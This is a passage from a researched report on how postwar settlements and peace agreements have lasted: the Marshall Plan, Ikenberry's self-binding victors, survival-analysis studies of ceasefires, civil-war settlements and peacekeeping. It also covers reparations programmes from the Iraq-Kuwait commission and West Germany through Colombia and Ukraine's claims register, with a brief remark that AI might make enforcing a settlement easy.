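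### Marshall aid and the debt agreement

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. Britain and France received the most, and West Germany got about $1.4 billion. The plan therefore mainly helped allies, though it also included a defeated enemy.

Marshall Plan aid was large by the standards of the time but small compared with the economies that received it, at around 2% of their national income a year. If a country invested all of the aid and earned a 15% return, its growth rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Western Europe grew by nearly 5% a year over the next two decades, so the extra investment from the aid can't have been the main reason.

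J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen (1993), in *The Marshall Plan*, argue that the conditions attached to the aid mattered more than the money. Each government had to promise to balance its budget, stabilise its currency and reduce trade barriers. It also had to deposit the value of its grants, in its own currency, in a special account and could spend those funds only with American approval. DeLong and Eichengreen think these conditions pushed governments away from price controls and towards market economies with large welfare states. The aid also made the change easier to bear, because workers and employers had less to fight over.

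This is plausible, but nobody can observe a Western Europe that received the money without the conditions. Britain received the most aid, yet kept many of its controls for years. In West Germany the most important reform was the new currency of June 1948, which the occupying powers introduced on their own authority before much aid had arrived. The historian Alan Milward went further in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), arguing that the recovery was already under way in 1947 and did not depend on American help.

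Later research has found clearer benefits within individual countries. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli, 2023) compared Italian provinces that received different amounts of reconstruction money. Farm output rose more in provinces that could repair more roads and railways, especially for perishable crops, which lose their value if they arrive late. Farmers there also bought more machines, and more industrial firms opened.

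In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019), Giorcelli studied a related programme that sent Italian managers to American factories. A budget cut excluded some firms that had originally qualified, which gave her a fair comparison group. Firms that took part had higher sales and productivity than the excluded firms for at least fifteen years. Other firms received American machines without the training, and their gains were smaller and faded sooner.

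These results show that even modest sums of well-chosen aid can do lasting good. But they have the same limitation as the studies of the Nazi vote. Comparing provinces can't measure the effect of anything that changed throughout Italy, including the policies that DeLong and Eichengreen think were decisive.

Germany also still owed money on the loans that had financed reparations in the 1920s. In the London debt agreement of 1953, West Germany's creditors roughly halved about 30 billion Deutschmarks of prewar and postwar debt and spread repayment of the rest over many years. They also postponed claims for reparations from the Second World War until a final peace treaty. Some interest on the Dawes and Young loans would fall due only if Germany reunified. Germany reunified in 1990 and made the last payment in October 2010.

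The creditors seem to have learned from the 1920s. They fixed a total that Germany could manage and avoided yearly bargaining over it. But part of this generosity came at the expense of people who were not creditors at the table, since many victims of the Nazis had to wait decades for anything. (Later reparations programmes did pay some of them.)

### Ikenberry's case for victors who bind themselves

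In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 to explain why a state that has just won a war would accept limits on its power. He argues that the winner can trade some of its present advantage for an order that will last after that advantage shrinks. Weaker states cooperate because institutions make the winner less likely to dominate or abandon them.

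Suppose there is 100 a year to divide. If the winner takes its share by force, it gets 70, the others get 10, and the remaining 20 goes on police and garrisons. After ten years the others catch up, and rivalry leaves each side with 40 a year for the next twenty. Under shared rules, the winner would get 60 a year and the others 40 for all thirty years. The winner's total would be 1,800 instead of 1,500, and the others' would be 1,200 instead of 900.

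The bargain makes sense for the winner only if it expects the others to catch up. If it could take 70 a year for all thirty years, it would collect 2,100 and do better by dominating.

In Ikenberry's account, the victors of 1815 bound themselves only by loose commitments. They made defeated France pay an indemnity and support an army of occupation, but they withdrew the army in 1818 and invited France to join their regular consultations. The great powers then avoided war with one another until the 1850s. Ikenberry thinks the commitments stayed loose partly because most of the governments were monarchies, whose promises depended on whoever was on the throne.

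In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson wanted a League of Nations to bind countries to the peace settlement, but the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. A promised American guarantee to defend France never took effect either. After 1945 the United States, whose lead over other countries was far larger than in 1919, helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, a system of trade rules and eventually the NATO alliance. Ikenberry adds that American democracy reassured other countries because they could follow its debates and lobby its officials. On his theory, a very large lead gives the winner more to offer and more reason to lock in its gains, while democracy makes its promises easier to believe.

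The United States kept many ways to avoid being bound by the postwar order. It has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. When its promise to exchange dollars for gold became too costly in 1971, President Nixon ended it. The alliance survived, which suggests either that partial restraint was enough for its partners or that they had no alternative.

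### Other explanations for why 1945 lasted

Fear of the Soviet Union is one of several simpler explanations that compete with Ikenberry's theory. The United States planned the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund before the Cold War began, which supports Ikenberry, but the most generous measures came later. Congress approved Marshall aid in April 1948, a few weeks after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In Japan, the Americans shifted from breaking up large companies to rebuilding the economy at about the same time.

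Fear of the Soviet Union cannot fully explain support for NATO, which grew from 16 members when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 to 32 by 2024. However, many of the new members joined because they feared Russia. None of this shows how the United States would have behaved without any rival.

The completeness of the defeat also matters. When Germany asked for an armistice in 1918, its armies were still on foreign soil, and nationalists could tell voters that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army. In 1945 foreign troops were in every German city.

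American troops also stayed in West Germany and Japan after the occupations formally ended, so a West German government that wanted to break the settlement would have had to confront them first. The Allies had left the Rhineland in 1930, and Hitler met no resistance when he sent his army back into it in 1936.

Finally, the new democracies had an economic boom, while the Weimar Republic had a depression. The Allensbach figures suggest how much the boom helped, and growth made it easier to resettle refugees and service debts. But the boom was partly a result of the settlement itself, which opened foreign markets and cut debt.

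| Settlement | Complete defeat | Foreign troops | Main flow of resources | Did the winner bind itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1815 | Yes | Three years | Out | Loosely | Great powers at peace for nearly 40 years |
| Germany, 1919 | No | Rhineland, until 1930 | Out, but offset by loans | Barely | Collapsed within 20 years |
| West Germany, 1945 | Yes | Still there | At first out, then in | Largely | Lasted |
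| Japan, 1945 | Yes | Still there | In | Partly | Lasted |
| East Germany, 1945 | Yes | Until after reunification | Out, heavily | No | Lasted about 40 years |

East Germany is the clearest evidence that harsh settlements can last. Its people paid far more than Germany had paid after Versailles and had no real vote, and in 1953 Soviet tanks put down an uprising. The order still lasted as long as the Soviet Union was willing to defend it with force, and fell within months when Mikhail Gorbachev declined to do so in 1989. A winner can therefore maintain a settlement for decades without the losing side's acceptance if enforcement is easy enough. This is worrying because AI might make enforcement very easy.

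France after 1815 fits the same idea poorly, because it paid a large indemnity under occupation and then rejoined the other powers. Its obligations were heavy but had a clear end, whereas payments under Versailles were due to run into the 1980s and enforcement faded after a few years.

It is much harder to say which features made the difference in West Germany and Japan. Both were completely defeated, and both had foreign troops, American support, a common enemy and rapid growth, so the cases can't show how much each factor contributed or whether one could have replaced another. They also leave open whether Versailles would have survived if the Allies had openly asked for 50 billion in 1919 and kept troops in the Rhineland until 1935, and whether Marshall aid would have secured democracy in an unoccupied country.

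## Statistical studies of which settlements lasted

Five settlements are too few to separate the effects of total defeat, foreign troops and generous terms. Political scientists have tried to do better by recording how dozens of wars ended, on what terms, and how long the peace lasted. Their results seem to conflict. Peace tends to last longer when one side wins outright, but some negotiated deals also last, especially if outsiders guarantee them and the parties carry them out.

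### How the studies work

The researcher first decides which conflicts count as wars. A common rule requires at least a thousand battle deaths a year. For each war that ended in the chosen period, the researcher records who won, what the parties agreed and whether foreign troops arrived, and then counts the months until the same parties fight again.

Many settlements never fail, or have not failed by the time the data end. The Korean War stopped with a ceasefire in 1953, so a researcher whose data end in 1998 knows only that the ceasefire lasted at least 45 years. Leaving such cases out would discard the most successful settlements. Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live after treatment, includes these cases.

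Survival analysis estimates the hazard, the chance that fighting restarts at a given moment if the peace has held until then. A common version of the model is *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*βx*), where *x* is 1 if the settlement has some feature, such as peacekeepers, and 0 if it does not. *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard *t* months after the war for a settlement without the feature. If *e*^*β* is 0.5, the estimated hazard for settlements with the feature is half that for settlements without it at every moment.

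Halving the yearly risk of renewed war makes a large difference over time. If the risk is 10% in each peaceful year, 59% of settlements survive five years and 35% survive ten. If it is 5%, 77% survive five years and 60% survive ten.

Negotiators don't choose peace terms at random, so comparing the failure rates of different agreements can give a misleading picture of what the terms do. Suppose that, without a detailed agreement, 100 ceasefires between bitter enemies each have a 60% chance of failing within five years, and another 100 between milder opponents each have a 20% chance. A detailed agreement would halve the risk in either group. If negotiators write detailed agreements mostly where they are worried, in 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones, then 26% of the detailed agreements fail, against 28% of the others, and the details look almost useless. If they instead write them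 in 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, the failure rates are 14% and 52%, and the details look much more effective than they are.

Researchers reduce this problem, called selection, by adding likely causes of difficulty to the model, such as the number of deaths, or by comparing only closely matched cases. Neither method accounts for factors that nobody recorded, such as whether a president privately meant to keep a promise.

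### Ceasefires between states

*Scraps of Paper* (Fortna, 2003) examined about fifty ceasefires between states since the Second World War and found that stronger agreements went with longer peace. An agreement might only reflect how likely the parties were to fight again anyway, so Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. The useful terms included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a commission gives two governments a way to deal with a border shooting before either retaliates.

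Fortna's *Peace Time* reports that states usually invest more in peace where it is hardest to achieve. This selection effect probably makes these terms look less effective than they are.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, agree that such terms help but think the division of the stakes often matters more. Suppose two states are fighting over something worth 100, and the stronger one expects to win 70 of it if the war continues, but outsiders press both to accept 50 each. If the stronger state would lose 10 by fighting another war, it can still expect a net 60, which is more than the 50 it has, so it has a reason to start again however well the agreement is drafted. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires produced by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently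 won the battles, presumably because both sides then had a similar idea of what more fighting would bring.

Later work has narrowed the claim about pressure. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019) covers every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and sorts them by how much the pressure harmed its targets. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure made no long-run difference, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina compared only similar ceasefires with and without pressure. Her explanation is that crippling pressure increases what a state would lose by fighting again. In the example above, if the stronger state would lose 30 instead of 10 by fighting again, it could expect only 40 from a new war and would do better to keep its 50.

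*In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2025) describes Eric Min's research on wartime negotiations, for which he collected daily records of battles and talks in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Min finds that talks tended to be sincere when the fighting clearly favoured one side and outside pressure to negotiate was low. Under heavy outside pressure, governments often used talks to help them fight. In the summer of 1948, for example, both Israel and the Arab states were secretly rearming during a truce while a UN mediator flew between capitals. Min also finds that before 1945 states negotiated less often, usually in response to a clear trend on the battlefield, and that those talks promptly ended wars. Since then outsiders have arranged far more of the talks, and more of them have failed.

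These findings are compatible with Fortna's because guaranteeing a settlement is different from pushing the parties to sign it. An outsider that stays to enforce a deal changes what each side can gain by breaking it, but if it loses interest after pressuring them to sign, it leaves behind terms that somebody wants to overturn. The foundation's article similarly warns that a ceasefire reached through American pressure on Ukraine would need massive outside involvement and would probably collapse if that commitment weakened.

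### Governments that victors install

A victor can also choose the defeated state's government to try to remove its reason for fighting. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires between states from 1914 to 2001 and found strong evidence that peace lasts longer after a victor imposes a government. The effect fades with time if the new government is a puppet, but not if it is a democracy. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* summarises the result as showing that a new regime keeps the peace more reliably than peacekeepers.

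Lo and colleagues also found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect, which contradicts Fortna. This may be partly because their study covers a longer period, which adds the two world wars, whose losers were thoroughly beaten. A victor can usually replace a government only after crushing its army, and a country without an army can hardly start another war. Lo and colleagues tested for changes in the balance of power, but their statistical model may not have fully separated the effect of the new government from the effect of the defeat that made it possible.

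Lo and colleagues' measure also covers only wars between states. An imposed ruler who depends on the victor is unlikely to attack it but may have to fight his own people. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by Alexander Downes reposted by Bunk, reports that over 40% of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. Sometimes the violence is part of removing the old regime. After a Romanian invasion ended Béla Kun's communist government in Hungary in 1919, his successor's "White Terror" killed about 5,000 people. Intervention did not cause all of the civil wars in the 40% figure, since unstable countries are more likely to attract intervention. Still, a settlement could count as a success by Lo and colleagues' measure even if it led to a disastrous civil war.

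Democracy is the more durable kind of imposed regime, but it is hard to impose. *Forced to Be Free* (Monten and Downes 2013) examined seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms led to democracy only where the country was already fairly rich and socially homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Germany and Japan met those conditions unusually well. A Belfer Center policy brief on this research points out that poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. The finding that imposed democracies keep the peace is therefore of limited use to a victor, which may not be able to create one.

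In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged fewer than a third successful. He found that occupations generally succeed only if they last a long time, but that long occupations provoke nationalist resistance that can defeat them. Success mostly came when the occupier and the population both feared a third country more than they resented each other, as in West Germany and Japan. In his later book of the same title, which covers 26 cases, he also found more failures than successes.

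Such totals depend heavily on definitions. Edelstein counted only occupations by powers with no long-term claim to the territory. A University of Maryland dissertation, *To Dictate the Peace*, counts 137 occupations resulting from wars between states from 1815 to 2003, more than five times Edelstein's total. It examines how heavily the occupier's demands burden the people who have to carry them out. Even in occupied Japan, politicians resisted American demands over regime change, economic stabilisation and rearmament.

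### Victory and negotiation in civil wars

After a civil war, former enemies have to live in one country, often under one government and with one army. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, calculated that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only about 20% of civil wars did.

Roy Licklider's *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (1995) used data on 91 civil wars since 1945 to compare how often war resumed after negotiated settlements and after military victories. About half of the settlements collapsed into renewed war, compared with about 15% of the victories. Licklider was testing Harrison Wagner's argument that victory destroys the loser's organisation, whereas a negotiated settlement leaves each side able to resume fighting. The difference appeared only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious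 ones. In those wars, victories were also more likely to lead to genocide, so Licklider concluded that outsiders who want to minimise violence face a dilemma.

Monica Duffy Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) extended the comparison to civil wars from 1940 to 2002 and again found that wars were more likely to recur after negotiation than after victory. Victories by rebels were the most stable. She suggests that rebels who win have already built a capable army and have reason to seek public support, and gives Uganda after 1986 as an example. But rebels who defeat a government are not typical, since they have usually survived years of war against a stronger opponent, and the qualities that helped them win may also explain why the war did not recur.

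The strategist Edward Luttwak's 1999 essay *Give War a Chance* argued that outsiders should more often let wars run until one side wins. The statistics give this only limited support, because they cover only what happens after a war ends. Suppose a government could either sign a deal today that has an even chance of failing, or fight for three more years and then win permanently. The victory would look better than the deal in the data, which would leave out the people who died during those three years.

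### Outside guarantees and peacekeepers

Walter argues that negotiations fail because of a commitment problem. Two states can make peace and keep their armies, but rebels and governments have to merge or disband theirs. Even a gradual plan eventually leaves one side unable to defend itself, and the other side only has to wait for that moment. During the war in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army while his opponents had every seat in parliament than the reverse.

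She tested this on the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if the sides had genuinely bargained over it, the opposition survived as a party that could still bargain, and the peace lasted at least five years. All six wars in which an outside power guaranteed the parties' safety ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the other 35. The guarantees ranged from a public promise by the Ethiopian emperor to tens of thousands of Syrian troops.

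Many of those 35 wars never had serious talks, however. A fairer comparison uses the 17 in which the sides negotiated:

| | Successful settlement | Decisive victory |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

Both exceptions to this pattern, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support Walter's theory, because neither side in those wars had an organised army to give up. Nothing else she measured predicted the outcome nearly as well. Three of the five military stalemates ended in settlements, but only five of the fourteen long wars did. It made no difference whether the parties could easily have divided the territory.

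Six cases is a small sample, though. If guaranteed settlements succeeded 70% of the time, six in a row would still succeed by luck about 12% of the time. Outside powers may also offer guarantees only when a deal is already close. Some of the coding is debatable too. Foreign troops left Laos and Vietnam after the ceasefires of 1973, and Walter counts neither case as a guarantee because the outsiders did not intend to stay. Excluding them fits her theory, but it also keeps the success rate at 100%. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

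Events after 1990 were a better test, and the results were mixed. In Bosnia, NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the 1995 peace agreement, and the war has not resumed. In Rwanda, a UN force of about 2,500 was in the country when the 1993 peace accord collapsed into genocide in April 1994. Walter's rule for a "moderate" guarantee required only 500 soldiers, so the force was large enough to qualify. But she also argued that a credible guarantor needs a strong interest of its own, enough force to punish violations and a visible willingness to use it, and the UN force in Rwanda met none of these conditions.

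Studies of peacekeeping have much larger samples. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports Fortna's estimate that UN missions reduced the risk of renewed war by about 50% between the end of the Cold War and 1999. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021), by Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna, reviews the research since then. It finds that scholars using different data and methods almost all conclude that peacekeeping makes renewed war less likely, and that it also limits the killing of civilians. Peacekeepers tend to go to harder cases, so selection is unlikely to explain these results.

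It is less clear why peacekeeping works. Most UN missions could not defeat either side's army and rarely try. They may help mainly by reporting violations, so that neither side mistakes an accident for the start of an attack, or by making it politically damaging to restart the war. The explanation matters when applying the finding to a much stronger party, because monitors who work by reassuring both sides would do little to restrain one that has nothing to fear from the other.

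### Sharing power and carrying out the deal

Power-sharing gives former opponents guaranteed positions that an election or a new president can't easily take away. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie looked for four kinds of it in 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998:

- Political power-sharing guarantees seats in parliament, cabinet or the civil service.
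- Territorial power-sharing gives a region its own government.
- Military power-sharing merges the armed forces in agreed proportions or lets a group keep its own.
- Economic power-sharing divides land, revenue or natural resources.

The more kinds of power-sharing a settlement included, the longer peace tended to last. Hartzell and Hoddie think the different kinds reinforce one another. For example, a group that loses an election still has its share of the army, so losing is less dangerous. An alternative explanation is that parties who already trust each other can agree on more things. This is hard to rule out because the data sets don't record how much the parties trusted each other.

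Walter's cases suggest that internal and external protection can partly replace each other. The 1972 agreement in Sudan had the weakest outside guarantee of the six but some of the most detailed internal terms. The south got its own government and enough tax revenue to run it, and northerners and southerners shared command of the army there equally. The 1958 agreement in Lebanon did little more than set up a four-member coalition cabinet, but about 14,000 American troops backed it.

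Walter codes Sudan's settlement as a success because the peace lasted more than five years. But President Nimeiry dissolved the southern government in 1983, and a second civil war began that lasted until 2005. The settlement's detailed terms had protected the south only until the government in Khartoum decided to break them.

The parties' actions may therefore be a better guide to whether a settlement will last than the terms they sign. In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson checked which pacts the parties carried out in 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out military or territorial pacts, but carrying out political pacts made no clear difference. Jarstad and Nilsson attribute this to how much each kind of pact makes a party give up. A rebel leader gives up little by accepting a ministry and can easily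 resign. Merging the armies gives an opponent inside knowledge of how one's own side fights, which only a party that means to keep the peace is likely to accept.

The Peace Accords Matrix at the University of Notre Dame has the most detailed records. It follows 34 comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2012 and scores up to 51 kinds of provision, such as disarmament, prisoner releases and police reform, every year for ten years. Madhav Joshi and Jason Quinn, who helped build it, found that peace lasted longer where the parties had carried out more of the agreement as a whole. Carrying out an agreement plausibly helps peace last, but part of the correlation probably arises because a failing peace leads to poor implementation. Rebels who are planning to return to war, for example, will not hand in their weapons.

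According to Caplan, Nilsson found that settlements signed by the government and every rebel group do not necessarily bring lasting peace.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about mediators. Walter found only a weak link between mediation and success, and argued that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their governments will offer. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) argue that timing matters, and that agreements last longer when a third party helps both design them and carry them out. In one of their cases, unarmed European and Asian monitors oversaw the agreement between Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement after 2005. The agreement has held for two decades without a foreign army to enforce it, which is hard to explain if only force makes promises believable.

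### How far the results really conflict

The studies of civil wars cover different periods and, more importantly, compare different things.

| Study | Sample | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider | 91 civil wars | 1945–1993 | Victories last longer, but only in identity wars |
| Toft | Civil war endings | 1940–2002 | Rebel victories last best |
| Walter | 41 civil wars | 1940–1990 | Guaranteed settlements last |
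| Hartzell and Hoddie | 38 negotiated endings | 1945–1998 | More kinds of power-sharing, longer peace |
| Jarstad and Nilsson | 83 agreements | 1989–2004 | Military and territorial pacts help once carried out |
| Peace Accords Matrix | 34 agreements | 1989–2012 | Fuller implementation, longer peace |

Hartzell and Hoddie, Jarstad and Nilsson, and Joshi and Quinn compared negotiated deals only with one another, so they can show that a well-protected deal outlasts a poorly protected one, but not that it outlasts a victory. Licklider and Toft compared victories with negotiated endings in general, including deals that nobody guaranteed and deals that the parties barely started to carry out. So the average deal could easily be riskier than the average victory while the best-protected deals last about as long as victories do.

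Coding rules also make the studies harder to compare. Walter does not count a treaty that fails within five years as a settlement, and she codes the war as a victory for whoever eventually wins it. Seven of her wars had such a treaty, including those in China, Greece and Vietnam. If these counted as failed settlements, eight of the fifteen wars with a signed treaty would have ended in a lasting peace. That is almost the same as Licklider's rate of about half, so the two studies' results are much closer than they appear from the headline figures.

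Results also depend on which documents a study counts. Mack, writing for the blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, separates peace agreements, which try to resolve what the war was about, from ceasefires, which only stop the fighting. Violence returned after 32% of peace agreements between 1950 and 2004, a lower rate than after ceasefires. Combining the two as "negotiated endings" therefore makes peace agreements look less durable than they are.

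The period studied matters because civil wars ended differently after the Cold War. Most of the victories in these data come from the decades before 1990, when the superpowers armed their preferred sides and large UN missions were rare. Negotiated settlements, and peacekeepers to support them, became much more common afterwards. Licklider's data end in 1993, so he could follow the newest deals for three years at most. But the period is not the whole explanation, because Toft still found an advantage for victory with nine more years of data.

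Differences in sample and period therefore explain much of the disagreement between the studies, but probably not all of it. Destroying the other side's ability to fight makes renewed war less likely. A negotiated deal has to reduce that risk in a harder way, by making both sides prefer peace while both can still fight.

Bumba Mukherjee (2006) found that political power-sharing lasted longer when a side that had clearly won offered it than when two sides agreed to it in a stalemate. In a stalemate, each side may suspect that it could do better by fighting on. After a clear victory, the loser has no such hope, so the winner can share power without inviting another war. Among the cases in these studies, this is the closest to a leading actor voluntarily giving up some of its power. However, it is one result from a modest number of cases, and the winners who offered to share power may already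 have been unusually moderate.

### Peace is not the same as justice

All these researchers measure whether organised fighting resumed. The absence of fighting matters because civil wars kill many people, but it is only weak evidence that people accept a settlement, and it is not evidence that the settlement is legitimate.

Zimbabwe is one of Walter's six successes. The 1979 agreement provided for a British-led force of 1,200, guaranteed seats for the white minority and free elections, and the war between the rebels and the white government never resumed. But from 1983 Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main black rival had the most support. Because one side did nearly all the killing, the violence does not count as a civil war, so the settlement is still classified as a success.

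A short test of durability can also miss a settlement's later consequences. Walter lists Guatemala in 1954, where American-backed rebels overthrew an elected government, as a decisive victory. No civil war followed for six years, so the outcome would pass a five-year test. But the war that began in 1960 lasted 36 years and killed about 200,000 people.

A winner strong enough to disarm every rebel would do best of all by these measures, however it treated the people under it.

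## What reparations programmes have paid and achieved

Ending a war does not by itself compensate a family whose house was destroyed. At Versailles the Allies argued mainly about how much one government could pay others, but most later reparations programmes start from the losses of particular people, companies and states. A war can produce millions of these claims and destroy the records that would prove them, which is more than ordinary courts could handle. Governments therefore usually create a special body to decide the claims in bulk.

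### How a programme works

The United Nations Compensation Commission dealt with losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. It completed every stage of the process, which few programmes of its size have done.

Somebody first has to establish liability. According to the United Nations' account of the closure of Iraq's compensation process, the Security Council reaffirmed in 1991 that Iraq was liable under international law for any direct loss or damage from its invasion of Kuwait, then set up a compensation commission and fund. Claimants therefore had to prove only the losses the invasion had caused them, not that it was illegal.

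The next decision is who may claim. People who had fled, the injured, relatives of the dead, companies and governments could all claim, and most individuals applied through their own governments. Only "direct" losses qualified, which excluded many others, such as businesses that lost trade because of the UN embargo on Iraq.

The commission asked for less proof where claims were small and numerous. Anyone who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait could claim a flat $2,500, or $4,000 if they gave up other claims, and staff checked names against travel records by computer. For individual losses of up to $100,000, staff examined a sample of claims and applied the results to the rest. Companies and governments had to document their losses in detail. Flat payments overpay some people and underpay others, but hearings are expensive. At $1,000 each, 900,000 hearings would have cost $900 million, two-fifths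 of the cost of paying everyone $2,500.

The money came from a levy on Iraqi oil sales, which began at 30% and ended at 3%, according to Rudaw. The money arrived late because Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms until 1996. While the Iraqi government was fighting Islamic State, payments stopped from October 2014 to April 2018, according to India Today's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*.

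A programme cannot close without filing deadlines and awards that nobody can appeal. The United Nations Compensation Commission received almost 2.7 million claims for $352 billion and made its last payment on 13 January 2022, according to its final report (2022). More than 1.5 million claimants succeeded and received a total of $52.4 billion, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022). That is about 15 cents for every dollar claimed, although every successful claimant received the full amount awarded.

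The commission paid small individual claims first, which partly addresses Lazar's complaint that compensation favours people who had more to lose. But it awarded $14.7 billion, more than a quarter of the total, to Kuwait's state oil company for a single claim. Iraqis who had not chosen the invasion bore the cost, and sanctions had already made many of them poor. Their government had little chance to contest the claims.

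### West Germany and Colombia

Israel had not existed when the Nazis committed their crimes, so it based its claim on what it had since spent taking in refugees. It put this at $3,000 each for about 500,000 people, or $1.5 billion, and asked West Germany for $1 billion. East Germany was supposed to pay the rest but never did. Many Israelis thought taking any money would amount to selling forgiveness. In January 1952 protesters stoned the parliament while it debated whether to negotiate, and it approved negotiations by only 61 votes to 50.

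In the Luxembourg Agreement that September, West Germany promised Israel 3 billion Deutschmarks, mostly in goods such as ships, steel and machinery. It promised another 450 million for the Claims Conference, an alliance of Jewish organisations that represented survivors outside Israel. Together these came to about $820 million. West Germany finished paying Israel on schedule in the mid-1960s.

West Germany also agreed to pass laws that compensated individuals. The main law drew about 4.4 million claims, and officials approved roughly two million. It left out most survivors in communist countries and many Roma, and forced labourers generally had to wait for a separate fund that opened in 2000. The Claims Conference still negotiates compensation with the German government every year, and total payments to individuals have passed $90 billion. The 1952 agreement itself accounts for less than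 1% of that figure.

Colombia passed its victims' law in 2011, while it was still at war with the FARC guerrillas. The state pays for harm by guerrillas and paramilitaries as well as by its own forces, and victims don't need to identify who harmed them. The family of someone who was killed or disappeared can receive up to 40 times the monthly minimum wage. A displaced household usually gets 17 or 27 times that wage. The law also provides for counselling, housing help and the return of stolen land.

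More than nine million people have registered, over a sixth of the population. The government made roughly a million compensation payments in the first ten years. At that pace, paying the seven million or so people who qualify would take about seventy years, but Congress has extended the law only to 2031.

| | Iraq and Kuwait | West Germany | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Security Council decision | Germany's own acceptance | National law |
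| Source of money | Levy on oil exports | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Amount paid | $52.4 billion | $820 million under the 1952 agreement, over $90 billion to individuals | Roughly $2 billion in ten years |
| Recipients | Over 1.5 million successful claimants | Israel and the Claims Conference, then individuals through about two million approved claims | Roughly a million payments, with over nine million people registered |
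| Duration | 1991–2022 | About 12 years for Israel, over 70 and continuing for individuals | Since 2011, due to end in 2031 |

Iraq paid because it had lost a war and the UN controlled its oil sales. Konrad Adenauer's government in West Germany had moral reasons to pay, but it also wanted the trust of its new allies. In Colombia, courts and voters could put pressure on the government. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would not face outside control as Iraq did, and might not need allies either. Pressure from its own citizens and courts might be the only remaining reason for it to pay.

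### Where Ukraine's claims stand in late 2026

Unusually, Ukraine is collecting claims before anyone has found a way to make Russia pay. Russia has not lost the war and can veto any Security Council levy, so the UN General Assembly recommended a register of damage in 2022. A group of states set one up the next year within the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia.

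The Register of Damage for Ukraine opened for claims in April 2024. By late September 2026 it covered all 43 planned categories, from torture to environmental damage, and had received 195,000 claims, of which it had recorded about 65,000, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026) reported that the number received had reached 210,000 by 21 November. LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) estimates that millions more may follow.

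An International Claims Commission, rather than the register, will decide how much anyone should get. Just Security describes it as an independent administrative body. By the end of December 2025, 35 states and the European Union had signed the convention to create it. By 1 October 2026 the number of states had risen to 40, but only nine of them and the EU had ratified, as ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reported. Germany's parliament approved the convention about two weeks later (Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026)). The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. A compensation fund is meant to follow. Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe told its assembly that trust in the system won't grow until people see a first real payment.

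The obvious source for that payment is the Russian state money that Western governments froze in 2022. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks, had €204 billion of it in September (Powers, 2026, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*). That is about $224 billion, or 43% of the $524 billion that the World Bank and its partners estimated in early 2025 that ten years of recovery in Ukraine would cost.

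In 2025 the European Commission proposed using Russia's frozen assets to back a loan that Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium led the opposition because it feared that Russia would sue and that other countries would stop trusting European institutions with their reserves. EU leaders dropped the plan that December and agreed that the EU would borrow the money instead.

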